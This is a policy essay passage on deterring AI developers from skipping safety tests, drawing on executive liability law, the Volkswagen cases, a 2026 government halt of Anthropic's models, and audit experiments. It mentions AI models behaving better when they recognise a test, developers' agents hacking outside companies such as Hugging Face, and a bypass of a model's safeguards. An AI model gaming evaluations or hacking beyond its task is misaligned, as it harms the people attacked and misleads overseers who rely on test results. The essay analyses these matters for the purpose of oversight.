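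The accounting researchers Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found in 2008 that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies manipulated their reported profits less through accounting estimates, a practice that had been rising until 2002, and more through real business decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Those decisions are usually lawful and harder for an auditor to object to.

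This suggests that executives responded to the Act, partly by moving to conduct that their signatures didn't cover. A manager who had to certify that an AI model passed every required test might likewise work harder to keep those tests easy. The study can't isolate the effect of requiring a signature, though, because the Act also tightened audits and the scandals had made investors more suspicious.

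Two studies provide some evidence on the effect of signatures alone. In summer 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear to their accounts. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found that share prices barely responded to whether executives certified. Beverly Hirtle of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that share prices did rise for banks, whose accounts are unusually hard for outsiders to judge. An AI developer's test results are also hard to judge from outside, so readers might learn more from a signature on them. But both studies measured investors' confidence, which could rise without any change in executives' conduct.

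Proving that an executive knew of wrongdoing is difficult. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification rules. All five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in its fraud, but a jury acquitted Scrushy in 2005 after he said they had hidden it from him.

### Liability without proof of intent

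Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine in American food and drug law, prosecutors can convict an executive of a minor crime without proving that the executive intended the company's violation or knew about it. They have to prove that the company broke the law and that the executive had the authority to prevent or correct the violation but did not. An executive who was powerless to prevent it has a defence.

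The leading case is *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, when inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. Park said he had delegated the problem to staff he trusted, but the Supreme Court upheld his conviction, for which he was fined $250.

Courts can even jail executives under the responsible corporate officer doctrine. After eggs from an Iowa company caused a large salmonella outbreak in 2010, its owner, Jack DeCoster, and his son Peter, who ran its operations, pleaded guilty under the doctrine. A judge sentenced each to three months in jail, although prosecutors had not shown that they knew the eggs were contaminated. An appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016.

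Giorgos Tsetis, who ran the hair-growth supplement company Nutrafol under this kind of responsibility, thinks it improved his decisions. In *Giorgos Tsetis: no one is personally accountable for AI* (Tsetis, 2026), he says personal exposure made him worry about risks missing from the safety checklist and gave him a reason to hear about problems early. He invests in Anthropic and xAI, so the liability he argues for could fall on people at companies he partly owns. This is still one executive's account of his own conduct, and prosecutors use the doctrine so rarely that its general effect on food and drug safety is difficult to measure.

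For AI, the doctrine would suit clear duties within a manager's control, such as running a promised test on the right version of a model. It would be a poor fit for cases where a competently run test missed a danger nobody knew how to detect.

### Britain's senior managers

Britain introduced its Senior Managers Regime for banks in March 2016, after a financial crisis in which regulators had struggled to hold individual bankers responsible. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities that the regulator approves in advance. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager only if it shows that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea before the regime began.

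The case most like a rushed AI release concerned TSB, a bank that moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018. The system failed, and many customers couldn't use their accounts. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not obtaining enough assurance that the contractor running the system was ready. Regulators had already fined TSB £48.65 million.

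Abarca's case shows that a regulator can trace a bad launch to one manager's inadequate checking without proving dishonesty. But the case took five years, far longer than one AI company's lead over its competitors usually lasts.

When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed reported a positive effect on individual behaviour, but firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator that. Fines on senior managers have also been rare, so any improvement probably comes more from dividing responsibilities in writing than from the expected penalty. Managers who know which failures they will have to explain may check more carefully, even if they don't expect to be fined.

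### The Volkswagen prosecutions

Volkswagen's engineers built diesel cars with software that recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. American regulators exposed this in September 2015.

In 2017 an American judge sentenced two Volkswagen employees to prison over the company's emissions cheating. James Liang, an engineer who had helped develop the software used to cheat the tests, received 40 months, and Oliver Schmidt, a manager who had misled regulators about it, received seven years. In May 2025 a German court sentenced two former managers to prison, one of them for four and a half years and the other for less, and gave two other defendants suspended sentences.

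The most senior executives fared better. Rupert Stadler, the former head of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, received a suspended sentence and a fine of €1.1 million after he confessed in 2023. American prosecutors charged Volkswagen's former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, but Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States. His German trial opened in September 2024, and the court suspended it within weeks because of his health. He has denied wrongdoing.

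The prosecutions did not deter everyone. Hino, a truck maker owned by Toyota, admitted in 2025 that it had submitted false emissions data to American regulators from 2010 to 2019. The fraud continued for about four years after Volkswagen was exposed and two years after the American prison sentences. Those sentences may have stopped or prevented cheating at other manufacturers, but nobody can count those cases. People already involved in a fraud also take a risk if they stop, because honest new results may expose the old ones.

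An AI model's tendency to behave better when it recognises a test usually emerges from training without anyone intending it. The Volkswagen cases would be a close precedent for a developer that deliberately trained a model to look safe on a known test, but they are much less relevant to one that failed to notice such behaviour.

### Perjury in California's first bill

The first serious American proposal for personal liability over AI safety was in SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The April text required developers of covered models to certify compliance every year "under penalty of perjury". The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign, according to the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), so the risk would have fallen on an executive rather than on the evaluators.

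Business groups criticized the clause. CalChamber (2024), California's chamber of commerce, called the bill's penalties excessively harsh and objected to the certainty that certification would require. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, warned in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that perjury carries up to four years in prison in California. It described a hypothetical case in which a criminal uses an innocent-looking email written by AI in an attack, and prosecutors then investigate the developer for perjury.

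That example is weak because perjury means swearing to something one knows is false, and a customer's later crime would not make an honest certificate perjury. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* similarly disputed the claim that developers could go to jail for mistakes in their safety case. CalChamber had a better point about certainty. If a form requires an executive to swear that a model is safe when the science can't establish this, an honest executive can't sign it. The drafters could have solved this by having executives swear to what the company had tested and found.

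Amendments to SB 1047 on 15 August 2024 removed the threat of perjury by turning the certificates into "statements of compliance", and created no new criminal liability, according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The bill's successor, SB 53, penalises the company. Anthropic has proposed a transparency law under which each company would name a corporate officer primarily responsible for its safety framework. Naming an officer would make it easier to find out who approved a decision, but would not by itself create a penalty.

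### Bills before Congress

Interest in prosecuting AI executives grew in autumn 2026, after developers disclosed that their agents had hacked outside companies and government websites. The economist Dean Baker (2026) argued in *On the Money* that existing criminal law could apply to the people who manage these companies. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the Hugging Face attack would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

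Individuals are hard to prosecute under the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because prosecutors have to prove intent, including that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. No one at OpenAI told the agents to break in. Johnson's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, a former Justice Department cybercrime official, would not look to current law for a charge. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted in the same article, thinks ignorance becomes a poor excuse after several similar incidents. Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, which requires no proof of fault, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

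Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) reports in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that the bill would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. Murphy said executives could go to jail.

Because the bill applies to what a developer "should have known," a developer that skipped testing for hacking ability could still be liable. If only actual knowledge counted, it could protect itself by not testing. A developer that ran the test would learn what safeguards it needed. But the bill covers only hacking, and prosecutors would still have to connect a particular executive with the missing safeguards.

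Other federal proposals put less weight on individuals:

- The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the Obernolte and Trahan draft, would set civil penalties of up to $10 million and possible criminal charges for violating an emergency order, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. This would deter people from defying a halt more than from skimping on tests.
- The SAFE AI Act exists only as an outline. Its sponsors promise civil penalties and emergency powers, and their announcement in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) mentions no penalties for individuals.
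- Hawley's GUARD Act, which a Senate committee passed in April, has criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexual conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves, according to the Office of Sen. Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

Florida has not waited for Congress: its suit against OpenAI also names Sam Altman.

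### What directors risk when a developer sells shares

If an AI developer sells shares to the public in the United States, section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue its directors, and everyone who signed the offering document, if that document contains a materially false or misleading statement. Investors don't have to prove that a director lied, but a director can avoid liability by showing that they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the statement.

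This could cover claims about safety evaluation. Suppose the document states that the company tests every frontier model for dangerous abilities before release, but it skipped the tests for one important model. Investors who lost money when this came out could sue the directors. Writing "we believe" in front of the claim would not necessarily protect them, because the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion can mislead if it omits important facts about its basis.

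After the sale, the executives' Sarbanes-Oxley certifications would cover any material statement about safety in the company's regular reports. Statements made elsewhere can also lead to penalties. In 2022 the SEC fined Boeing $200 million and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, $1 million for misleading investors about the safety of the 737 MAX after two fatal crashes. Neither admitted the findings.

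However, securities law protects investors, so a neglected test that endangered the public but would not have affected the share price might not count as material. Courts also tend to treat claims such as "safety is our priority" as too vague to mislead anyone, so directors can reduce their exposure by approving only vague claims. The likely gain is more carefully worded claims, and perhaps some directors who ask to see the test results before approving them.

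### Insurance and the size of the penalty

Company directors are about as well protected from paying damages themselves as police officers are. Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner searched 25 years of American cases up to 2005 and found only 13 in which outside directors of public companies had paid damages or legal costs themselves. Insurers or the company paid in the other cases. Insurers were also to pay most of Volkswagen's 2021 settlement with its former executives. They were to contribute €270 million, while former chief executive Martin Winterkorn agreed to pay €11.2 million and three others about €6.6 million between them. Shareholders later challenged the settlement in court.

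Lawmakers can partly prevent employers and insurers from covering individuals' penalties. British financial regulators, for example, prohibit firms from paying an employee's regulatory fine or insuring against it. Insurance also can't spare someone a prison sentence or a professional ban.

The form of the penalty matters because people gain very different amounts from a shortcut. In the earlier example, launching a week early was worth $210 million to the developer. A chief executive with 2% of the shares would gain about $4.2 million of that. Suppose the manager who approves the release gets a $300,000 bonus for meeting the date, and that a five-year ban would cost the executive $50 million in lost pay and the manager $2.5 million:

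| Penalty | Chance of punishment needed to deter the chief executive | Chance needed to deter the manager |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine, paid by the company | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |
| $1 million fine, paid personally | No chance is high enough | Above 30% |
| Five-year ban | Above 8.4% | Above 12% |

A fixed fine would fall hardest on the person with less to gain and less power. A ban on holding a post is a larger penalty when the post is more valuable, much as a deployment halt is a larger penalty when the model is more valuable. A ban would work less well on a founder who could give up the title and keep control through shares.

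### Blame, records and recruitment

Prosecutors often find it easier to convict the employee who handled the test than the executive who created the pressure. The longest American sentence in the Volkswagen case went to a mid-level manager. The only individual American prosecutors charged over the 737 MAX was Mark Forkner, a technical pilot who had dealt with regulators, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Assigning responsibility in advance, as Britain does, makes it harder to shift blame onto subordinates. But a developer could appoint a compliance officer to take the blame, so the law would have to place the duty on someone with real power to stop a release.

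Liability discourages written records most when prosecutors must prove knowledge, because a memo may then be the best evidence against its recipient. If managers can defend themselves by showing that they took reasonable steps, the same memo can help them, since it may show that they investigated a warning and acted on it. Some records kept for this purpose will be defensive paperwork, but they would still give an investigator more to examine than an unrecorded conversation.

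Capable people may refuse jobs that carry personal liability. This is a serious concern for evaluators, who are scarce and whose honest mistakes are hard to distinguish from careless ones, so they should be liable only for deliberate falsification. The concern is smaller for chief executives, whose pay already reflects a lot of risk, and British banks have continued to fill their senior posts since 2016. The managers in between are the difficult case. A manager who could lose a career over one release may demand tests that add little, and the company may then find reasons to leave that manager out of decisions.

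### When a signature would change conduct

A signed statement is most likely to change conduct when it describes facts that the signer can check. "This model is safe" is a prediction, and a careful executive would either refuse to sign it or qualify it until it meant nothing. It would be more useful for the executive to certify that the developer ran every test in its framework on the version it is releasing, that the system card reports all the results, and that the list of exceptions is complete. Before signing, the executive would need to ask the evaluators whether this was true. The evaluators could sign for their own tests, which would give them a written record if someone above them changed the results.

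Someone who can delay the launch has to sign the statement before the approval decision. A person who signs afterwards can only confirm what has happened or admit to a breach. The law should also penalise a signer who made no reasonable effort to find out whether the statement was true, since otherwise the safest course is to sign without asking. It should not penalise a signer for honestly disclosing a gap, though the company may still have to close the gap before releasing the model.

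Finally, the signer has to bear the penalty personally and expect that someone may compare the statement with the test records. A ban, or a fine that the company can't reimburse, would fall on the signer. But even a severe penalty would have little effect if the signer didn't expect anyone to check the records, because a false statement about a test can look exactly like a true one.

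## What do orders to halt deployment achieve?

A halt usually costs an AI developer far more than a fine, and it can take effect within hours. In June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to take its two most powerful models offline for almost three weeks. Anthropic brought them back with a new safeguard and promised officials more access before future launches. But the case is weak evidence that halts make developers test properly, because officials were worried about a way around the model's safeguards and did not find that Anthropic had skipped any tests.

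### Four kinds of halt

Halts differ in what they stop and who pays for them:

- Refusal to release: the developer can't launch a model until it has completed the tests. No customers depend on the model yet, so the developer bears most of the cost.
- Suspension: the developer takes a released model offline until it meets some condition. Customers lose a product they are already using.
- Permanent withdrawal: the model never returns. Developers replace their models so often that this may cost little more than a suspension of six months.
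- Ban on internal use: the developer's own staff can't use the model. Developers rely on their best models for coding and research, so this could delay the next model too.

The EU can ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the United States has no halt designed for AI.

Delay is expensive because its cost rises with the model's value and competitors are close behind. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors may also worry about the next halt. When the June order arrived, Anthropic had just filed to sell shares to the public after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI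 models*, thought the order could deter investors, but Anthropic still listed its shares in November.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to vetted partners for defensive cybersecurity. The American and British governments reviewed Fable before its release, according to CEPA, a foreign-policy institute.

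Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, told officials on the evening of 11 June that its researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. The researchers had used it to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one.

Anthropic and government officials disagree about what happened the next day, according to press accounts collected in Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #2*. A source at Anthropic said that officials called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A senior White House official said the government turned to export controls only "after begging them for hours to work with us". According to officials, Amodei asked for more time and information and did not commit to withdrawing the model.

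The formal order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, "until further notice". He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

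### Was the order lawful?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chip technology to China, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users in a limited group of countries, including China and Russia, but his order applied to foreigners of every nationality. He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

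The main legal question is whether letting someone use a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls that reading a considerable stretch. Users see the model's answers but never its weights, the numbers that make up the model. The department had also previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Its best reply is probably that a foreign company could train a rival model on Fable's answers. But the same rules exclude compiled software from the ban on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from the compiled version.

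In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic to the department. He thought it had a plausible claim to control dangerous answers, such as help with cyberattacks, but that to justify blocking all foreign access it would need to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak. He also pointed out that the House had passed a bill in January extending export law to remote access, which suggests that members doubted existing law covered it. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, and the department lifted the order a week later, before the courts had settled the question.

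Undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the department had acted without a review by other agencies and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

### How serious was the flaw?

David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon work, and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. There was some reason for concern. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic itself had judged Mythos too great a cyber risk to release publicly. The safety of the public version therefore depended on its safeguards. On launch day, a researcher at Britain's AI Security Institute reported "substantial progress" towards a much broader bypass, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

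Anthropic replied that Amazon's method was narrow and exposed nothing unusual. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one. It also says that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong, both before and after the order. Critics also worried about the precedent. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that a rule like this could let the government switch off any model, because all software has vulnerabilities that need patching.

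The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't fully judge the dispute. The public information supports asking for a quick repair much better than it supports cutting off every user. A broad bypass of Fable's safeguards would have been a stronger reason to cut them off.

On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. Lutnick said the company had also agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according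 to AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*.

### Did the order deter anything?

Nobody in government publicly accused Anthropic of skipping a test. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that officials, Britain's AI Security Institute, private groups and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. It also said it had warned at launch that people would find some ways round them. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic rushed the launch, but his evidence is mostly the launch's timing and some clumsy safeguards.

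A halt encourages testing only if testing makes a halt less likely. Suppose a developer that tests properly has a 30% chance of an 18-day halt, and one that skips a test has a 40% chance. Skipping the test adds only 1.8 days of expected delay, which won't deter a developer that saves a week by skipping it. If officials halt models over flaws common to all developers' models, careful developers are about as likely to face a halt as careless ones.

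Such an order could even discourage testing by outsiders. Amazon found the flaw by looking for it, and a developer that fears a halt may give its partners less chance to look. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export* objects that the order fell on a company that had heavily restricted its model and spoken openly about the dangers. But a developer that keeps testers away risks having criminals find a flaw first.

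The order suggests that the threat of a halt can make developers cooperate with officials. Later in June, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and OpenAI did so. OpenAI had just seen a competitor receive the order after refusing a request to withdraw a model, though it might have agreed anyway.

Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to models and their safeguards, assign staff to work alongside government evaluators, and monitor reports of bypasses around the clock. These promises expanded existing practice, since Anthropic had already been working with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years. They are also weaker evidence than an actual change in testing would be.

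There is little sign that other developers changed their tests because of the order. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training that summer and added systems that detect and stop suspicious activity by their agents. OpenAI's system alerts staff within 30 minutes and pauses the activity if they can't resolve the alert in that time. But both companies acted after their own agents had misbehaved in security tests, which is a much more obvious explanation than the June order.

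### Halts in medicine and aviation

American regulators have halted drug trials and grounded aircraft for decades. These cases show what a halt can achieve when the regulator has clear authority and technical staff:

| Halt | Trigger | Length | What ended it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Pennsylvania gene-therapy trials, 2000 | A volunteer's death, after which inspectors found broken trial rules | The institute never resumed human trials | The university closed its human trials programme | Federal agencies demanded monitoring plans for gene-therapy trials |
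| Novavax flu vaccine trials, 2024 | A report of nerve disease in one earlier volunteer | 26 days | A corrected diagnosis of a disease not known to be linked to vaccination | Nothing in the vaccine |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Two crashes that killed 346 people | 20 months in the United States | Approval of new software, wiring changes and pilot training | Congress tightened the rules for certifying aircraft |
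| Boeing 737 MAX 9, 2024 | A panel blew out in flight | About three weeks | Inspection and repair of each aircraft | The regulator capped Boeing's production |

The FDA's power over drug trials is the closest precedent for blocking the release of an AI model until tests are complete. A company must send the agency its plans and safety data before first testing a drug on people, and can normally begin after 30 days unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold". The published grounds for a hold include too little information to assess the risk, so a company knows in advance that it can expect a delay if it skimps on animal tests.

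Unless patients face immediate and serious danger, the FDA tries to resolve the problem with the company before imposing a hold. It must explain the hold in writing within 30 days. Once the company has answered every point, the FDA has another 30 days to respond. It can impose a partial hold, for example by stopping higher doses while the rest of a trial continues.

The Pennsylvania case most resembles an AI developer cutting corners. Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, died in September 1999 during a gene-therapy trial. The FDA found that researchers had enrolled him although he didn't meet the trial's criteria, and had failed to report earlier side effects properly. In January 2000 it halted all the institute's human trials. After the death, the National Institutes of Health asked researchers running similar trials for overdue reports and learned of 691 serious adverse events, only 39 of which they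 had reported to it before. It made that request before the FDA halted the institute's other trials, so most of the reports came in response to the death and the request rather than the halt.

A halt can cost a company far more than a fine, as the grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX shows. By January 2020 Boeing estimated that the grounding would cost it more than $18 billion. The criminal fine in its 2021 settlement was $243.6 million, less than 2% of that. The grounding also forced Boeing to fix software that could push the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor.

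Boeing's safety problems continued after regulators grounded the 737 MAX in 2019. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a newer 737 MAX because workers had failed to reinstall the bolts that held it. Later that year federal prosecutors concluded that Boeing had broken its 2021 settlement with them by failing to run an adequate compliance programme. A halt seems to work best when the regulator can name the fault and check the repair. It is less reliable at making a company careful about faults nobody has found yet.

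### Costs to users and rivals

Regulators may hesitate to use such a drastic remedy even when they have good reason to. After the first 737 MAX crash, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. It let the aircraft keep flying with new instructions to pilots while Boeing worked on the software. Less than five months after the first crash, a second killed 157 people, and the agency grounded the aircraft only after China, the European Union and many others had done so. Regulators would be less likely to hesitate over smaller steps, such as limiting an AI model to vetted users or switching off one ability, much as the FDA can impose a partial hold on a clinical trial.

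Suspending a model also disrupts its users. The British politician Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies lost access overnight in June, according to SiliconANGLE. American customers lost access too, although the formal order covered only foreign nationals. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised business customers to trace every tool that relied on the models, including tools that called them automatically. Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 remained available, which reduced the disruption for some. A halt before launch avoids most of these problems. A regulator that has to suspend a released model can exempt critical users or allow a few days to switch if the danger isn't immediate.

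Halting one developer's deployment helps its competitors. During the June order, customers could still use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said could find the same vulnerabilities. The advantage to competitors makes a halt a stronger deterrent, because the developer falls behind them as well as losing revenue. It also gives competitors a reason to exaggerate one another's flaws. Officials should therefore have their own experts reproduce a reported danger before acting, and test comparable models in the same way.

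### Copies and internal use

A regulator can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. It can make the developer remove the files from its own website, but other copies will remain in use. The Lawfare article also describes such a release as irreversible and compares it to shipping chips abroad. For downloadable models, only a halt before release can prevent the harm, so the developer should have to complete more of its tests by then.

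Halting a model's release doesn't stop the developer from using it internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July came from OpenAI's internal testing, so a ban on selling them would not have prevented the attack. Amodei has proposed that the government should be able to block dangerous training and internal use as well as releases, under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary decisions. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports this power but doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk is so immature (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

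### Anthropic's voluntary delay

Developers sometimes halt their own work. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage saying that no safety or security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also said it would experiment with waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that improves later ones.

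The delay may set Anthropic back less than its length suggests, since smaller-scale research continued. Lifland reports that his group's model of AI progress gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect. If Anthropic applied it throughout the period of rapid progress that the group expects, the model predicts it would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A regulator choosing what to halt faces the same problem, because stopping the most visible activity may do little to reduce the risk.

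Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a delay is a sacrifice or ordinary scheduling. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use the time for later stages of training. Investors didn't seem alarmed, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's trading is poor evidence of what a delay costs, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors will punish any company that slows down.

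Even so, a developer that pauses alone can't be sure its competitors will do the same. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards group, welcomed the summer's training pauses but told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. A halt ordered by law could apply the same rule to every developer.

### Designing a credible halt

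The threat of a halt is most useful if developers know in advance what would cause one. A missing test, or a test of the wrong version of a model, makes a good trigger because a regulator can confirm it from records. A flaw in a model's safeguards is harder to define. Anthropic has proposed scoring each bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first measure. Governments could adopt a similar system, but they shouldn't let companies set the threshold for halting their own models.

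An initial halt should be short, perhaps 14 days, so that officials can act on incomplete evidence without doing enormous damage if they are wrong. To extend it, they would have to present new findings or show that the developer hadn't fixed the problem. Lutnick's order had no end date, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to cooperate but left its customers unable to plan.

Officials should publish their reasons for halting a deployment, except for details that would help attackers. If they say they halted a model because its developer skipped a test, other developers can check whether they have made the same mistake. From the June order, competitors could learn that a bypass might lead to a halt, but not how serious the bypass had to be or whether better testing would have protected them.

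The order should also state what the developer must do to have it lifted. If the developer skipped a test, that could mean running it on the right version and letting an outside evaluator check the records. Having to run the missing test is a weak deterrent on its own, so a regulator would also need to add a fixed number of days for a deliberate shortcut. It should add those days only after giving the developer a hearing and establishing the breach, but the first 14 days could begin as soon as there is good reason to suspect a danger.

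## Who would discover that a developer had cut corners?

A developer's employees are the most likely to notice that it has skipped or distorted a safety test, because most of the evidence is inside the company. Outside auditors could notice too if they saw the same records, but an experiment in India suggests that auditors' honesty depends heavily on who chooses, pays and checks them. Researchers and watchdog groups can catch missing reports and broken promises, but they can rarely tell from published documents that a test was bad.

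### No defendant to object

When an AI developer skips a safety test, nobody outside the company has both the knowledge and the motive to expose it. Competitors would gain from exposing the shortcut but can't see it. By contrast, a defendant in a criminal case has a strong reason to expose an illegal search and was often there when it happened.

A skipped test also leaves little evidence, perhaps only a gap in a spreadsheet and a message about the launch date, whereas an illegal search that finds drugs produces an arrest report and the drugs themselves. Even a disaster might not reveal the shortcut, because a well-tested model can cause harm too.

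A penalty deters only if detection is likely enough. In the earlier example, an 18-day halt deterred a developer from taking a seven-day shortcut only if the chance of punishment was above 39%. California's SB 53 relies on companies to disclose evidence about their own practices and on public bodies to verify it, as Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*. They add that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

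### Auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as companies usually do for financial audits. An auditor who filed false readings could lose its certificate, but officials did little to check. Plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. That was less than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors were probably making them up.

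Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. Their two-year experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly selected half the plants in each region for new rules:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random.
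- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that any reading had a 20% chance of a recheck.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

Under the old rules, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they looked believable. The new rules reduced false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at once reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

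Average pollution at the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Honest audits seem to have worked because the regulator could act on them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They did find some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

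Rechecking an AI evaluation would be easier in one way than rechecking a plant's emissions, because a stored model stays the same while emissions change from day to day. But two honest evaluators can get different scores from the same model if one is better at eliciting its capabilities, so a recheck would not always expose a false report. Randomly assigning evaluators to developers would also be harder, since few groups can test frontier models well.

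### What AI auditors would need to see

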